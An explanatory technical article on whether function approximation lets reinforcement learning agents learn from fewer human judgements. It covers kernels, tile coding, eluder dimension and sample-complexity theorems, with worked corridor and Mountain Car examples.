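# Why function approximation lets a reinforcement learning agent learn from less human feedback

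## Human feedback, tables and function approximators

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person guides the agent as it learns, by judging its behaviour, comparing pieces of it or suggesting what to do. The person's time is normally the scarce resource, so much research is about training equally good agents with fewer human inputs. A widespread idea is that an agent needs fewer inputs if it fits a function to what the person has told it instead of filling in a table, because a function extends each judgement to similar situations.

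### States, actions, rewards and values

Mountain Car is a classic test problem for reinforcement learning. A car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill to its right. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it has to back up the opposite slope first to gain speed. The *state* is the information about the current situation that the agent uses to choose an action, here the car's position and velocity. There are three *actions*: push left, push right, or leave the engine off. After each action, the agent receives a new state and a number called the *reward*, which in this problem is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy that collects the most total reward, which here is the one that reaches the top in the fewest steps.

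Each reward covers only one step, which is often too little information for choosing an action. Suppose the car is rolling left through the bottom of the valley. Pushing right, towards the goal, slows it down, while pushing left takes it higher up the left slope and gives it more speed for the return. Both actions earn −1, so only later rewards distinguish them. A *value function* estimates the total reward the agent can expect from a given point onwards. The form most useful for choosing actions is Q(s, a), the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 1 and the car needs 60 steps after pushing left but 90 after pushing right, counting the push itself, the two values are −60 and −90, and an agent that picks the action with the highest value pushes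 left.

### How a person enters the loop

The reward for Mountain Car can be written in one line, but nobody can do that for a robot that tidies a house. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) use such a robot as a running example in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. It arrives pre-trained, then has to learn where its new owners want things put away and which behaviours they would rather not see. The owners can give it feedback by watching what it does and reacting.

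The simplest feedback is a judgement of good or bad on what the agent has just done. It is popular because a non-expert only has to click "+" or "−" (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021, *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*). A score also conveys how good or how bad, but people find it hard to give scores reliably. For this reason, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which presents a system that learns from human preferences, argues for comparisons. The person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, which is much easier than scoring. However, each answer carries little information, and because it concerns two whole clips, the learner still has to work out which steps in them led to the preference.

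The person can also suggest an action ("push left here"). This is the most direct help, but the person must know what a good action would be. *CueLearner* (2025) uses an intermediate form called relative feedback, in which the trainer picks from a few options for improving the agent's action and doesn't have to supply the best action.

Each of these inputs counts as one *feedback signal*. In the systems that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi survey, feedback can add to the reward, change the policy directly, steer which actions the agent tries, or combine with the agent's value function.

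### Why there is never enough of it

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give three reasons why it is usually impractical for a person to act as the reward function and score every step: it takes too much effort, the agent has to wait for each score before it can continue learning, and people struggle to produce consistent numbers. The effort alone would rule it out in complex environments, where an agent can need millions of steps.

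People give nowhere near that much feedback. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had volunteers sort crates in a virtual workshop while a robot moved the crates around. The volunteers could give a thumbs up or thumbs down for whether the robot kept enough distance. In sessions of at most 15 minutes, volunteers who chose when to rate gave 5.2 ratings on average, and those whom the system prompted gave 9.2. Four of the 48 participants gave no ratings and were excluded from the analysis. A dedicated trainer would give far more, but a trainer who also has other work to do, as these volunteers did, is a realistic case. Prompting raised the number of ratings without a credible increase in mental load, but the unprompted ratings reflected much better how safe people had felt. The number of ratings is therefore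 an imperfect measure of how much a person has told the agent.

People also give less feedback as training goes on. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the amount of feedback per 200 steps rose early on and then fell steeply in all four training conditions. Fatigue is one explanation. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) proposes another, that people judge an agent against its earlier behaviour. In an experiment with a virtual dog, users watched it behave badly, passably or well for two episodes, and then judged its behaviour in a final one. They tended to respond positively if the dog had been bad before and negatively otherwise. So feedback can decrease because the agent has stopped improving, and the same action in the same state can be praised early in training but criticised later.

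Human feedback is also delayed. By the time a person notices and reacts, the agent has moved on, so the feedback may refer to one earlier state or to a whole stretch of behaviour. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) adds two more realistic problems to its simulations. The person responds only with some probability at each step, and at some point leaves for good, before the agent has finished learning. The earlier algorithms in the comparison learned worse when feedback ended early.

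One way to reduce human feedback is to have the agent ask for it less often. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent has an explicit feedback budget and asks only when its progress stalls or reverses, which cut the amount of feedback nearly in half at the same performance. Function approximation could instead help the agent learn more from each answer.

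### Feedback efficiency is not sample efficiency

*Feedback efficiency* refers to how few human inputs an agent needs to reach a given level of performance, while *sample efficiency* refers to how few steps in the environment it needs, whether or not anybody comments on them. Improving one does not necessarily improve the other.

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, provide about the cleanest separation one could ask for. Their agents learn from a fixed store of recorded steps, 2 million for one maze and 4 million for a larger one, so the number of steps can't vary. All that varies is which states get a reward label. Choosing the states at random, they had to label 2.25% of the distinct states in the smaller maze and 2.88% in the larger to reach 95% of the return that full labelling gives. With their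 best selection rule they needed 0.20% and 0.15%. That is an eleven-fold and a nineteen-fold saving in labels with no change at all in sample efficiency. (The labels came from the benchmark's own reward function, so nobody got tired.)

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a study of language models, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of a standard method trained on 200,000. Each label recorded a choice between responses.

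The number of steps an agent needs and the amount of human feedback it needs are related, which is why people confuse them. If someone comments at a steady rate, an agent that learns in half as many steps takes up half as much of that person's time. Lee and colleagues point out that an influential earlier method for learning from comparisons needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience, but relied on a learning algorithm that needs a great many steps, so the feedback could still be a lot of work. For example, half a per cent of ten million steps is fifty thousand steps for someone to look at.

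Some recent work still conflates sample efficiency with the amount of human help an agent needs. *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training robots with human help, attributes the many human interventions in existing systems to low sample efficiency. It reports that the method raises success rates by 24.9% and reduces human interventions by 9.3%. Only the second, smaller figure measures the person's work.

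### Tables and function approximators

A *tabular learner* keeps a separate entry for every combination of state and action. If H(s, a) stands for the agent's current guess at what the person thinks of action a in state s, and the person gives a signal h, the update is

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [h − H(s, a)]

where the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new signal. Every other entry stays exactly as it was. This has a real attraction, since no judgement can spoil another, and with enough feedback each entry can become as accurate as the person's judgements allow.

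A table can need more feedback than a person can give. In Mountain Car, position and velocity are continuous, so the car almost never returns to exactly the same state, and a table of exact states would store each judgement and almost never use it again. The usual remedy is to divide each range into intervals. With 100 intervals each, there are 10,000 cells, and with three actions, 30,000 entries. A trainer who gives one signal every three seconds for an hour produces 1,200 signals, which reach at most 4% of the entries, and fewer if the car keeps returning to the same cells. A robot arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, needs fourteen numbers instead of two, and even ten intervals for each make 10¹⁴ cells. Camera images would need far more. The lack of feedback is a bigger problem than memory, because no person could comment on more than a tiny fraction of such a table.

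Wider cells would help, because dividing each state variable into ten intervals instead of 100 leaves only 300 table entries. But one judgement then applies to every state in a cell, even if the person would have judged some of those states differently. Because it no longer treats each state separately, the coarser table is already a crude function approximator.

A *function approximator* predicts the quantity for any state from a limited set of shared parameters. The simplest is a linear model, H(s, a) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, where the x's are *features* (numbers that describe the state and action) and the w's are weights that the agent learns. A deep neural network also uses learned weights, but it has many more of them and can represent a much wider range of functions. There are typically many fewer weights than states, so changing one weight alters the predictions for many states. The agent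 can therefore guess the quantity for a state it has never visited. However, because states share weights, the predictions usually can't be exactly right for every state, and correcting one prediction also changes others, even when those changes are unwanted.

### The claim

In their survey, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi say that deep interactive methods benefit mostly from function approximation because it minimises the feedback needed for good results. It does so, they write, because "human knowledge is injected into multiple similar states instead of only one". Their example is *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), which trained an agent to play Atari Bowling from 15 minutes of human feedback. *CueLearner* similarly says that training a model that imitates the teacher and can generalise to new states is more scalable than using the teacher's input directly.

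The claim is too loose to accept or reject as it stands. The mechanism doesn't require a deep network, since a linear model also shares weights. In another passage, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi credit the same spreading of feedback with tackling "sample inefficiency", which concerns how much experience the agent needs rather than how much human feedback. They also report mixed results from one set of experiments in which participants programmed their own functions for judging which states are similar. These functions sped up the agent's learning in a simulated soccer game but made its performance worse in Super Mario.

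It helps to take the claim apart into three questions.

Whether feedback on one state spreads to other states depends on how the update works, and one can calculate this for a given function and set of features.

Calculation alone cannot show whether spreading feedback across states reduces the amount needed. Changing a prediction in a thousand states helps only if it changes in the right direction in most of them. A system with a neural network also usually differs from a tabular one in several other ways that could explain a saving. An experiment would therefore have to count the human inputs each system needs to reach the same performance, while controlling for those other differences.

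Generalizing feedback across similar states can mislead the agent. In Mountain Car, a car rolling slowly left at the bottom of the valley and one rolling slowly right differ only slightly in velocity, but "push left" is good advice for the first and bad advice for the second.

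## How one judgement changes predictions in other states

For a linear model, a short calculation shows how far one judgement moves every other prediction that shares its weights.

### One step of learning

Write φ(s, a) for the list of features and w for the list of weights, so that the model's prediction is their inner product w·φ(s, a), the sum of each weight times its feature. If the person gives the signal h, the error is e = h − w·φ(s, a). Gradient descent, the usual learning method, moves the weights in the direction that shrinks the squared error ½e² fastest. The derivative of the prediction with respect to each weight is simply the matching feature, so the step is

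w ← w + α e φ(s, a)

Now take any other state s′ and action a′. Their features are the same as before and only the weights are new, so the prediction there changes by

α × e × φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′)

The step size and the error are the same for every pair, so the inner product of the two feature lists determines how much the judgement changes each prediction. For a linear model this formula is exact, even for large steps.

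Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, applied this update to human feedback. Their method, TAMER, the forerunner of Deep TAMER, fits a model of the trainer's signals and picks the action with the highest predicted signal. In Mountain Car the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so Knox and Stone assumed that each signal referred to behaviour 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. They averaged the features of the steps in that window, and a step entirely inside it counted for 37.5% of the average. One key press therefore changes predictions for the car's recent steps and for other states with similar features. Steps without a signal caused no update, because the trainer might not have been paying attention.

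Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that a table is a special case of the same model. In a table, every combination of state and action has its own feature, which is 1 for that combination and 0 for all others. The feature vectors of two different combinations then have an inner product of zero, so a judgement about one combination changes only the prediction for that combination.

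Designers can also mix the two approaches. If each action has its own copy of the state features, a judgement on "push left" changes the predictions for "push left" in similar states but not those for "push right". Sherstov and Stone (2005), in *Function Approximation via Tile Coding*, separated directions of travel in this way.

### A corridor with overlapping tiles

Tile coding covers the states with several overlapping grids, called tilings. Each tile is a feature that equals 1 when the state lies inside it and 0 otherwise. The inner product of two states' feature vectors is therefore the number of tiles the states share.

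As an example, an agent has only one action in a corridor of 100 cells, numbered 0 to 99. Four tilings cover the corridor with tiles 20 cells wide, and each tiling starts five cells after the previous one. Cell 50 lies in four tiles, which cover cells 35–54, 40–59, 45–64 and 50–69. All tile weights start at zero, so the agent predicts 0 everywhere. The person watches the agent act in cell 50 and says "+1". The error is 1, so a step size of 1/4 raises the weight of each of the four tiles to 1/4.

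The prediction at cell 50 is now 1. Cell 55 shares three of its tiles and gets 0.75, cell 60 shares two and gets 0.5, cell 65 shares one and gets 0.25, and cell 70 shares none and stays at 0. The predictions at the same distances to the left match these, and in total the one judgement has changed the predictions for 35 cells.

A step size of 1/4 corrects the whole error at once because cell 50 has four active tiles. People's judgements are inconsistent, so a real system would normally take smaller steps. With a step size of 1/40, all the numbers above would be a tenth as large, but their proportions would be the same. The *generalisation width*, the distance from the judged state over which an update noticeably changes predictions, depends on the tiles, not the step size.

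Wide tiles can still make fine distinctions. Cells 50 to 54 share all four tiles, so they always get the same prediction, but cell 55 can get a different one. The finest distinction is therefore five cells, the tile width divided by the number of tilings. Sherstov and Stone prove that evenly shifted tilings along one dimension can represent exactly the same functions whenever this ratio is the same. A plain table with one entry for every five cells could therefore represent any set of predictions that the four tilings could. The table and the tilings would learn differently, though, because the first "+1" would change five cells in the table, compared with 35 with the tilings.

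### Gaussian features and kernels

With tiles, predictions fall off in steps, but radial basis features make the decline smooth. Each feature has a centre c and a width σ. Its value in state s is exp(−(s − c)²/2σ²), which is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 on both sides.

To find how far a judgement spreads, multiply the values that two states s and s′ have for the same feature. With m as the midpoint between the states, the product is

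exp(−(c − m)²/σ²) × exp(−(s − s′)²/4σ²)

The inner product sums this product over all centres. If the centres are evenly spaced and close together, the first factor sums to almost the same value wherever m lies. The spread therefore depends only on the distance between the states, through exp(−(s − s′)²/4σ²).

For the corridor, the centres are at every fifth cell and σ is six cells. The step size is about 0.47, so that the prediction at cell 50 again rises to 1. The table compares the results of the first "+1".

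| Cell | One entry per five cells | Four tilings | Gaussian features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 55 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 65 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

Knox and Stone used Gaussian features of this kind in Mountain Car, where the two dimensions are position and velocity. In the standard version of the problem, position spans 1.7 units and velocity only 0.14, so a single width suited to position would make nearly all velocities look alike. The designer therefore has to give each dimension its own width or rescale the dimensions first.

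A function that takes two states and returns the inner product of their features is called a *kernel*, written k(s, s′). It gives another way to look at what the agent has learned. Starting from zero weights, every update adds a multiple of one judged state's features, so after n judgements the prediction in any state s′ is

α [e₁ k(s₁, s′) + e₂ k(s₂, s′) + … + e_n k(s_n, s′)]

where e₁ is the error that the agent found at the first judged state, and so on. A prediction for a state that nobody has judged is a sum of past corrections, each weighted by similarity. Choosing features and choosing a measure of similarity are therefore the same decision.

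A kernel measures the similarity of two states only by how much an update at one influences the other. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that two states can be similar in this sense while their current values differ widely.

### Deep networks

A deep network has no fixed list of features to multiply, but the derivation carries over if the gradient takes their place. Let θ stand for all the network's weights, and g(s, a) for the list of derivatives of the prediction H(s, a) with respect to each of them. A gradient step changes θ by α e g(s, a). For small steps, the prediction elsewhere changes by its own derivatives times that change in the weights:

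change in H(s′, a′) ≈ α × e × g(s, a)·g(s′, a′)

The inner product of gradients is called the *neural tangent kernel*. In a linear model the gradient is φ, so the expression reduces to the earlier formula. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) derived the same expression for networks that predict long-term value in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*. The approximation's error grows with the square of the step size, and Achiam et al. list steps too large for the approximation as one way training can fail.

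Comparisons work in much the same way. Suppose the person prefers A to B, and the system fits a *reward model*, a function that predicts how good something is from human judgements and then serves as the reward. For a linear model with the usual loss for comparisons, the predicted reward of a third item C changes by

α × p × φ(C)·(φ(A) − φ(B))

where p is the probability that the model had given to the wrong answer. C gains if its features match A's better than B's. If A and B are clips and the model adds up rewards over steps, φ(A) is the sum of the features over the steps in the clip.

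Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used this kind of calculation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* to explain why two ways of turning a language model into a reward model can lead to different predictions, even with the same network, comparisons and loss. One adds a linear layer on top of the model's internal representation of a response, and the other calculates the reward from the probability that the model gives to the response. With the linear layer, the kernel depends on the internal representations, which tend to reflect meaning. When the reward comes from probabilities, the kernel also depends on which exact words the responses share.

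The experiment used a few hand-written answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement, and trained both versions to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the version with the linear layer was still perfect, while the version based on probabilities was right about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training must have moved its predictions for the paraphrases in the wrong direction. The difference was smaller with ordinary chat data, and the version based on probabilities did as well or better when the topic changed to mathematics or code. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that the same human feedback can affect other predictions very differently depending on how a system computes them.

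### Why similarity changes during training

In a linear model, the features stay fixed during training, so the kernel does too. In a neural network, the derivative for a weight in one layer depends on the weights in other layers. Training changes those weights, which changes the gradients and therefore which states count as similar.

A network small enough to work out by hand shows the effect. A household robot can slow down, and two features describe its situation: x₁ is +1 if it is holding something fragile and −1 if not, and x₂ is +1 in the kitchen and −1 elsewhere. The network computes u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ in its hidden layer and multiplies the result by v. Its tangent kernel for two situations x and x′ is

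(u·x)(u·x′) + v² (x·x′)

Holding a glass in the kitchen is represented by (1, 1), and holding it in the hall by (1, −1). If training starts with u = (0, 0) and v = 1, the kernel between these two states is initially 0, so a first judgement in the kitchen does not change the prediction for the hall.

Suppose the owner approves of slowing down when the robot holds something fragile and disapproves otherwise, regardless of the room. If the network trains in small steps on all four combinations equally until its predictions are right, it ends with u ≈ (0.79, 0) and v ≈ 1.27. The kernel between glass in the kitchen and glass in the hall is now 0.62, compared with 3.85 between glass in the kitchen and itself. A new judgement of glass in the kitchen would therefore move the prediction for glass in the hall 16% as far as the prediction for glass in the kitchen, in the same direction. It would move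 the prediction for something unbreakable in the kitchen just as far as the one for glass in the hall, but in the opposite direction. Fragility now counts for more than the room because the judgements depended on it.

This doesn't always happen. If v starts at 10, u only has to reach about (0.1, 0) to fit the same judgements, and the kernel keeps almost the same proportions throughout. Researchers call this the *lazy* regime, and contrast it with *feature learning*, in which the kernel changes noticeably. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) adds a stricter test for useful features, requiring the kernel to become better aligned with the task than it was at the start.

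Very wide networks can also be lazy. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) proves that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers, even though a reinforcement learning agent keeps training on new data. But this result depends on how the network scales with width. For a simplified model, *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives conditions under which the kernel changes as fast as the loss does.

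Practical networks seem to learn features, and most of the change comes early. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained image classifiers normally at first, then froze the tangent kernel and finished training with it. Freezing the kernel after three or four passes through the data cut the error to a third or less of the untrained kernel's. A kernel frozen after 30 to 90 passes did about as well as a network trained normally for 200.

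That is encouraging, but each of their image collections contains 50,000 labelled training examples, and each training pass uses all of them. A person training an agent might give a few hundred judgements. A network that starts from random weights will probably spread the effect of most of those judgements to other states according to a similarity that has little to do with the task, which is one reason to train an encoder beforehand on data that needs no human input. Feature learning isn't always an advantage either. According to earlier work reviewed in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021), lazy learning can be faster though less robust, and how much feature learning improves generalisation depends heavily on the task and the network.

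### What the spread assumes

None of these updates involves any evidence about what the person thinks of the neighbouring states. The agent assumes that states with similar features call for similar judgements. To make this precise, let H*(s, a) be the judgement the person would give if asked, and d(s, s′) the distance between two states. The assumption is that, for some constant L,

|H*(s, a) − H*(s′, a)| ≤ L × d(s, s′)

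This smoothness condition is called a Lipschitz condition, and L is the most that the person's judgement can change per unit of distance. If the agent copies a correct judgement to a state at distance δ, its error there is at most Lδ. If the person's feedback was off by up to ε, because they misclicked or were inconsistent, the error is at most Lδ + ε.

A linear model's predictions vary smoothly with its features. Two predictions can differ by at most the length of the weight vector times the distance between the two feature lists, so states with nearly identical features get nearly identical predictions unless the weights are very large. Anyone who chooses features for such a model is assuming that states with similar features should get similar predictions, whether or not they say so. Sherstov and Stone do say so, and they justify generalisation by arguing that typical problems have continuous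 value functions. That is plausible for many physical tasks, but a continuous function can still change very steeply. Their argument also concerns long-term value, and a person's opinions may not vary as smoothly from state to state.

Most updates pass on only part of a correction. Let κ be the fraction that reaches s′, such as 0.5 at ten cells in the corridor, and let e′ be the error at s′ before the update, so that the error afterwards is e′ − κe. For positive κ, the prediction at s′ improves only if e and e′ have the same sign, so that it moves in the right direction, and κ|e| is less than 2|e′|, so that it doesn't overshoot by more than the original error. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) calls an update's influence constructive or destructive based on direction alone, which is enough when steps are very small.

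Suppose "+1" is exactly right for cell 50 in the corridor. The condition then implies that the first update cannot make the prediction for any cell worse as long as the person's judgement takes at least 22 cells to fall from +1 to 0, which is slightly more than the width of a tile. If the judgement can fall faster, the prediction for cell 69 is the first at risk because that cell is 19 cells away, even though it shares only one tile with cell 50.

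The same condition explains why wide generalisation can help early in training and do harm later. Sherstov and Stone had agents cross a grid with a cliff, choosing a direction and a number between 0 and 1 that affected how reliably they moved. The agents used one, three or six tilings for that number, all at the same resolution, and more tilings meant wider generalisation. When the penalty for falling off the cliff was 100 points, agents with more tilings learned faster at first, because a single fall also lowered the estimates for similar numbers. By about episode 55,000, the more tilings an agent had, the worse it did. Most estimates were nearly right by then, so a correction that spread to neighbouring estimates was likely to overshoot. These agents learned from rewards rather than human feedback, but their updates spread in the same way.

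Theorists often assume more than smoothness. Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are exactly linear in the features. This lets them prove a limit on the agent's total loss that depends on the number of features, not the number of states. If the environment is only approximately linear, the limit gains a term proportional to the number of steps. More experience then no longer guarantees that the average loss per step goes to zero, because no choice of weights fits exactly.

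An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted rating can tolerate some error in its predictions. Knox and Stone note that a model of the trainer leads to the same behaviour as the trainer's own judgements whenever it ranks the actions in the same order. Suppose the trainer rates one action higher than another by a margin m in state s. Each rating can change by at most Lδ over a distance δ, so the order of the two actions must stay the same in every state closer to s than m/(2L). This region can be large where one action is clearly better. Near a point where the best action changes, as in Mountain Car when the car's velocity passes through zero, the margin can be small, and then a judgement is safe to copy only to states very close by.

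## How many judgements are needed, and in which states to ask for them

The number of judgements an agent needs depends on how far each one generalizes to other states and how much the person's answers vary from state to state. In the corridor of 100 cells, we can count the judgements needed exactly.

### Counting in the corridor

Suppose the right answer is "+1" in every cell and the person never makes a mistake. A table with one entry per cell needs 100 judgements. With the four tilings, a judgement at cell 50 makes the predictions positive in cells 35 to 69. A judgement at cell 15 does the same for cells 0 to 34, and one at cell 85 for cells 70 to 99, so three judgements give the right sign everywhere. Four judgements, at cells 12, 37, 62 and 87, bring every prediction to at least 0.5.

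Three judgements are enough only because the person's answer is the same everywhere, which the agent can't know in advance. The tilings can represent a different answer for each of the 20 stretches of five cells. If the person's opinion varied that much, the agent would have to ask about every stretch and fit all 20 answers together. A plain table with one entry per five cells would also need 20 judgements. The same approximator can therefore need anywhere from 3 to 20 judgements, depending on how much the person's opinion varies.

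The number of judgements needed to cover the states also grows quickly with the number of state variables. If one judgement covers a third of the range of each variable, each action needs 3 judgements for one variable, 9 for the two in Mountain Car, and 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, for a robot arm described by fourteen. That is far fewer than the 10¹⁴ cells in the arm's table, but still far more than a person could give.

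A linear model of the same fourteen numbers, plus a constant, has 15 weights. If the person's scores were a linear function of those numbers, 15 well-chosen scores without errors would determine all the others. Assuming a form for the whole function can therefore save far more judgements than spreading each judgement to a few more similar states.

### The eluder dimension

The household robot example shows why counting weights tells us how many judgements are needed. Suppose the robot's prediction for slowing down is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with the same features for fragility and the kitchen as before. Once the owner has scored a glass in the kitchen, (1, 1), and a glass in the hall, (1, −1), the robot can calculate both weights. It can then use them to predict the scores for the two situations without a glass, whereas with a table the owner would have to score all four situations.

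The *eluder dimension* extends this kind of count to functions that aren't linear. A new state depends on the states already judged if any two functions the agent might fit must nearly agree on the new state whenever they nearly agree on the judged ones. Otherwise it is independent, and a judgement of it could still help tell the functions apart. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every state is independent of the states before it. For a given tolerance ε, two functions nearly agree on the judged states if their squared differences there add up to at most ε², and on the new state if they differ by at most ε. Every state in the sequence has to be independent at one common tolerance, which may be ε or larger.

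*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) proves that the eluder dimension of a linear model with d features is at most of order d, times a logarithmic factor that depends on the tolerance. For a finite set of states, the eluder dimension can't exceed the number of states. According to *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014), it can reach that limit when the value at one state gives no information about the values at the others, as in a table.

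Neural networks fare much worse. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that the eluder dimension is already exponential for a single ReLU neuron, whose output stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. Such a neuron can be zero almost everywhere and positive only in one small region, so judgements elsewhere don't reveal whether the region exists. With many inputs, there is room for exponentially many such regions. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) proves that the standard bound for a linear model passed through a curve requires the curve's slope to stay away from zero, a condition the ReLU's flat stretch violates. This is a worst case, and trained networks may generalise much better, but guarantees based on the eluder dimension are of little use for predicting how they will do.

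### Kong and Yang's theorem

*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) gives the most direct guarantee on the number of human answers needed. The agent acts in episodes of H steps, and each action is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0). When the agent asks about an action in some state, the person says "good" with probability f*, and the action really is good if f* is above 1/2.

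1. The agent explores without any reward from the task. It gives itself a bonus for trying states and actions that it knows little about, and records what happens.
2. It draws up a list of questions for each of the H steps. Each time, it looks for the recorded state and action on which two functions can differ most while nearly agreeing on everything already on the list.
3. The person answers the questions. The agent fits a function to the answers by least squares and treats every action with a predicted probability above 1/2 as good.
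4. The agent plans a policy from the learned rewards and its recording, without acting in the environment again.

The list doesn't depend on the person's answers, so they can go through it in one sitting. The same recording can also be used for other tasks, each of which needs only new answers.

Kong and Yang prove that, with high probability, this gives a nearly optimal policy after a number of questions of order

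H × dim² / Δ²

up to logarithmic factors. Here dim is the larger of the eluder dimension and another measure of how rich the set of functions is, and for a linear model both are of order d. Δ is the margin by which the person beats chance: f* must differ from 1/2 by more than Δ for every state and action. If the person is always right at least 80% of the time, Δ is about 0.3.

The number of questions depends on the square of dim/Δ because of how quickly disagreement shrinks. Leaving out logarithms, the disagreements at the first N questions add up to at most about dim × √N. The largest remaining disagreement never grows, so after N questions it is no larger than the average of those N disagreements, which is at most about dim/√N. This bound falls to about Δ once N reaches dim²/Δ². With suitable constants, every prediction on the recorded data is then within Δ of the person's true probability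 and on the correct side of 1/2, so rounding it to good or bad removes the remaining error.

That is why the theorem's limit on the number of questions doesn't depend on how close to optimal the policy has to be. It doesn't depend on how complex the environment's transitions are either, because the agent learns about those on its own. But the agent does have to explore for longer to find a policy closer to optimal. With a finite number of states, the number of episodes grows with 1/ε², where ε is now the loss that the designer will tolerate.

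### The same procedure with a table

Kong and Yang compare their result with standard reinforcement learning, in which the agent observes a reward at every step and must observe more rewards to learn a better policy. But their agent differs from a standard one both in exploring before it asks for judgements and in fitting a function. An agent with a table could also explore first, so a fair comparison would replace the function with a table and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

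With a table, the person has to answer several times for each entry, and the agent takes the majority. If the person is right with probability 1/2 + Δ, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that the majority of n answers is wrong with probability at most exp(−2nΔ²). Collecting ln(N/p)/(2Δ²) answers per entry is therefore enough for all N entries to be right with probability at least 1 − p. For the Mountain Car table with 30,000 entries, a person who is right 80% of the time and p = 0.05, this is 74 answers per entry, or 2.2 million in total.

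This count doesn't depend on the target accuracy either. Using the function replaces the number of entries in the count with dim². Ignoring constants and logarithms, the function has the better guarantee for 30,000 entries only if dim is below about 173, the square root of 30,000. Both counts are upper limits, so the real break-even point may be different.

The theorem's limit can be far higher than the number of questions needed. Kong and Yang simulated a random two-step problem with 20 states, up to ten actions and a linear model with five features. The simulated person had a margin of only 0.05. Without constants and logarithms, the formula gives 20,000 questions, but about 150 were enough for a loss of 0.01. The formula is useful for seeing how the count grows, but not for planning how many questions to ask. To get the loss down to 0.02, the agent needed about 70 questions if it chose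 them and about 200 if it picked them at random. Both versions fitted the same five-feature function, so the difference measures the benefit of choosing questions. The simulation did not compare the linear model with a table.

### What the theorem assumes

The person's response function has to be among the functions the agent can fit. If it isn't, all the candidate functions can give the same wrong answer, and the agent has no reason to ask for a judgement.

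The fixed margin is hard to satisfy. If the probability of saying "good" varies continuously, it has to pass through 1/2 where the better action changes, as at zero velocity in Mountain Car, and there the margin is zero. Kong and Yang offer a weaker assumption, which allows such states if the agent rarely encounters them. The limit on the number of questions then depends again on the size of the environment and the target accuracy. Even in the most favourable case it grows with 1/ε⁴, so halving the tolerated loss ε multiplies it by 16. The limit is therefore independent of environment size and target accuracy only for tasks in which every judgement is reasonably clear-cut.

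The number of questions needed also depends heavily on the size of the margin. According to the formula, a person who is right 55% of the time has to answer 36 times as many questions as one who is right 80% of the time. The formula also assumes that answers are independent, so that mistakes average out, but someone who has misread a scene once will probably misread it again. *Beyond Labels* (2026), which studies how to ask people for help in classification, makes a similar assumption and warns that fatigue or the context of a question can make it false.

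Finally, the agent has to know the features in advance. If a network learns them while the person is answering, the measure of similarity changes, and questions that looked different at the start can turn out to be near-duplicates. The theorem also doesn't count any judgements used to find good features, and finding features that make dim small is much of the problem.

### Counting comparisons

Similar counts exist for comparisons between clips. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the person prefers clip A to clip B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−D)), where D is the total reward of A minus that of B. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) notes that such answers depend only on differences in reward, so they can't reveal a constant added to every clip's reward. This makes little difference in a linear model, where *Is RLHF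 More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) treats the constant as one more feature, which changes d to d + 1 in the bound on the eluder dimension.

For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) prove in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that about κd³/ε² comparisons are enough to find a policy within ε of the best. The number depends on ε because no margin is guaranteed. The factor κ reflects how lopsided the answers can become. It equals 2 + exp(D) + exp(−D), where D is the largest possible difference in reward between two clips, so κ is about 5 if D is 1 and about 22,000 if D is 10. When one clip is far better, almost everyone picks it, so the answer reveals little about how much better it is.

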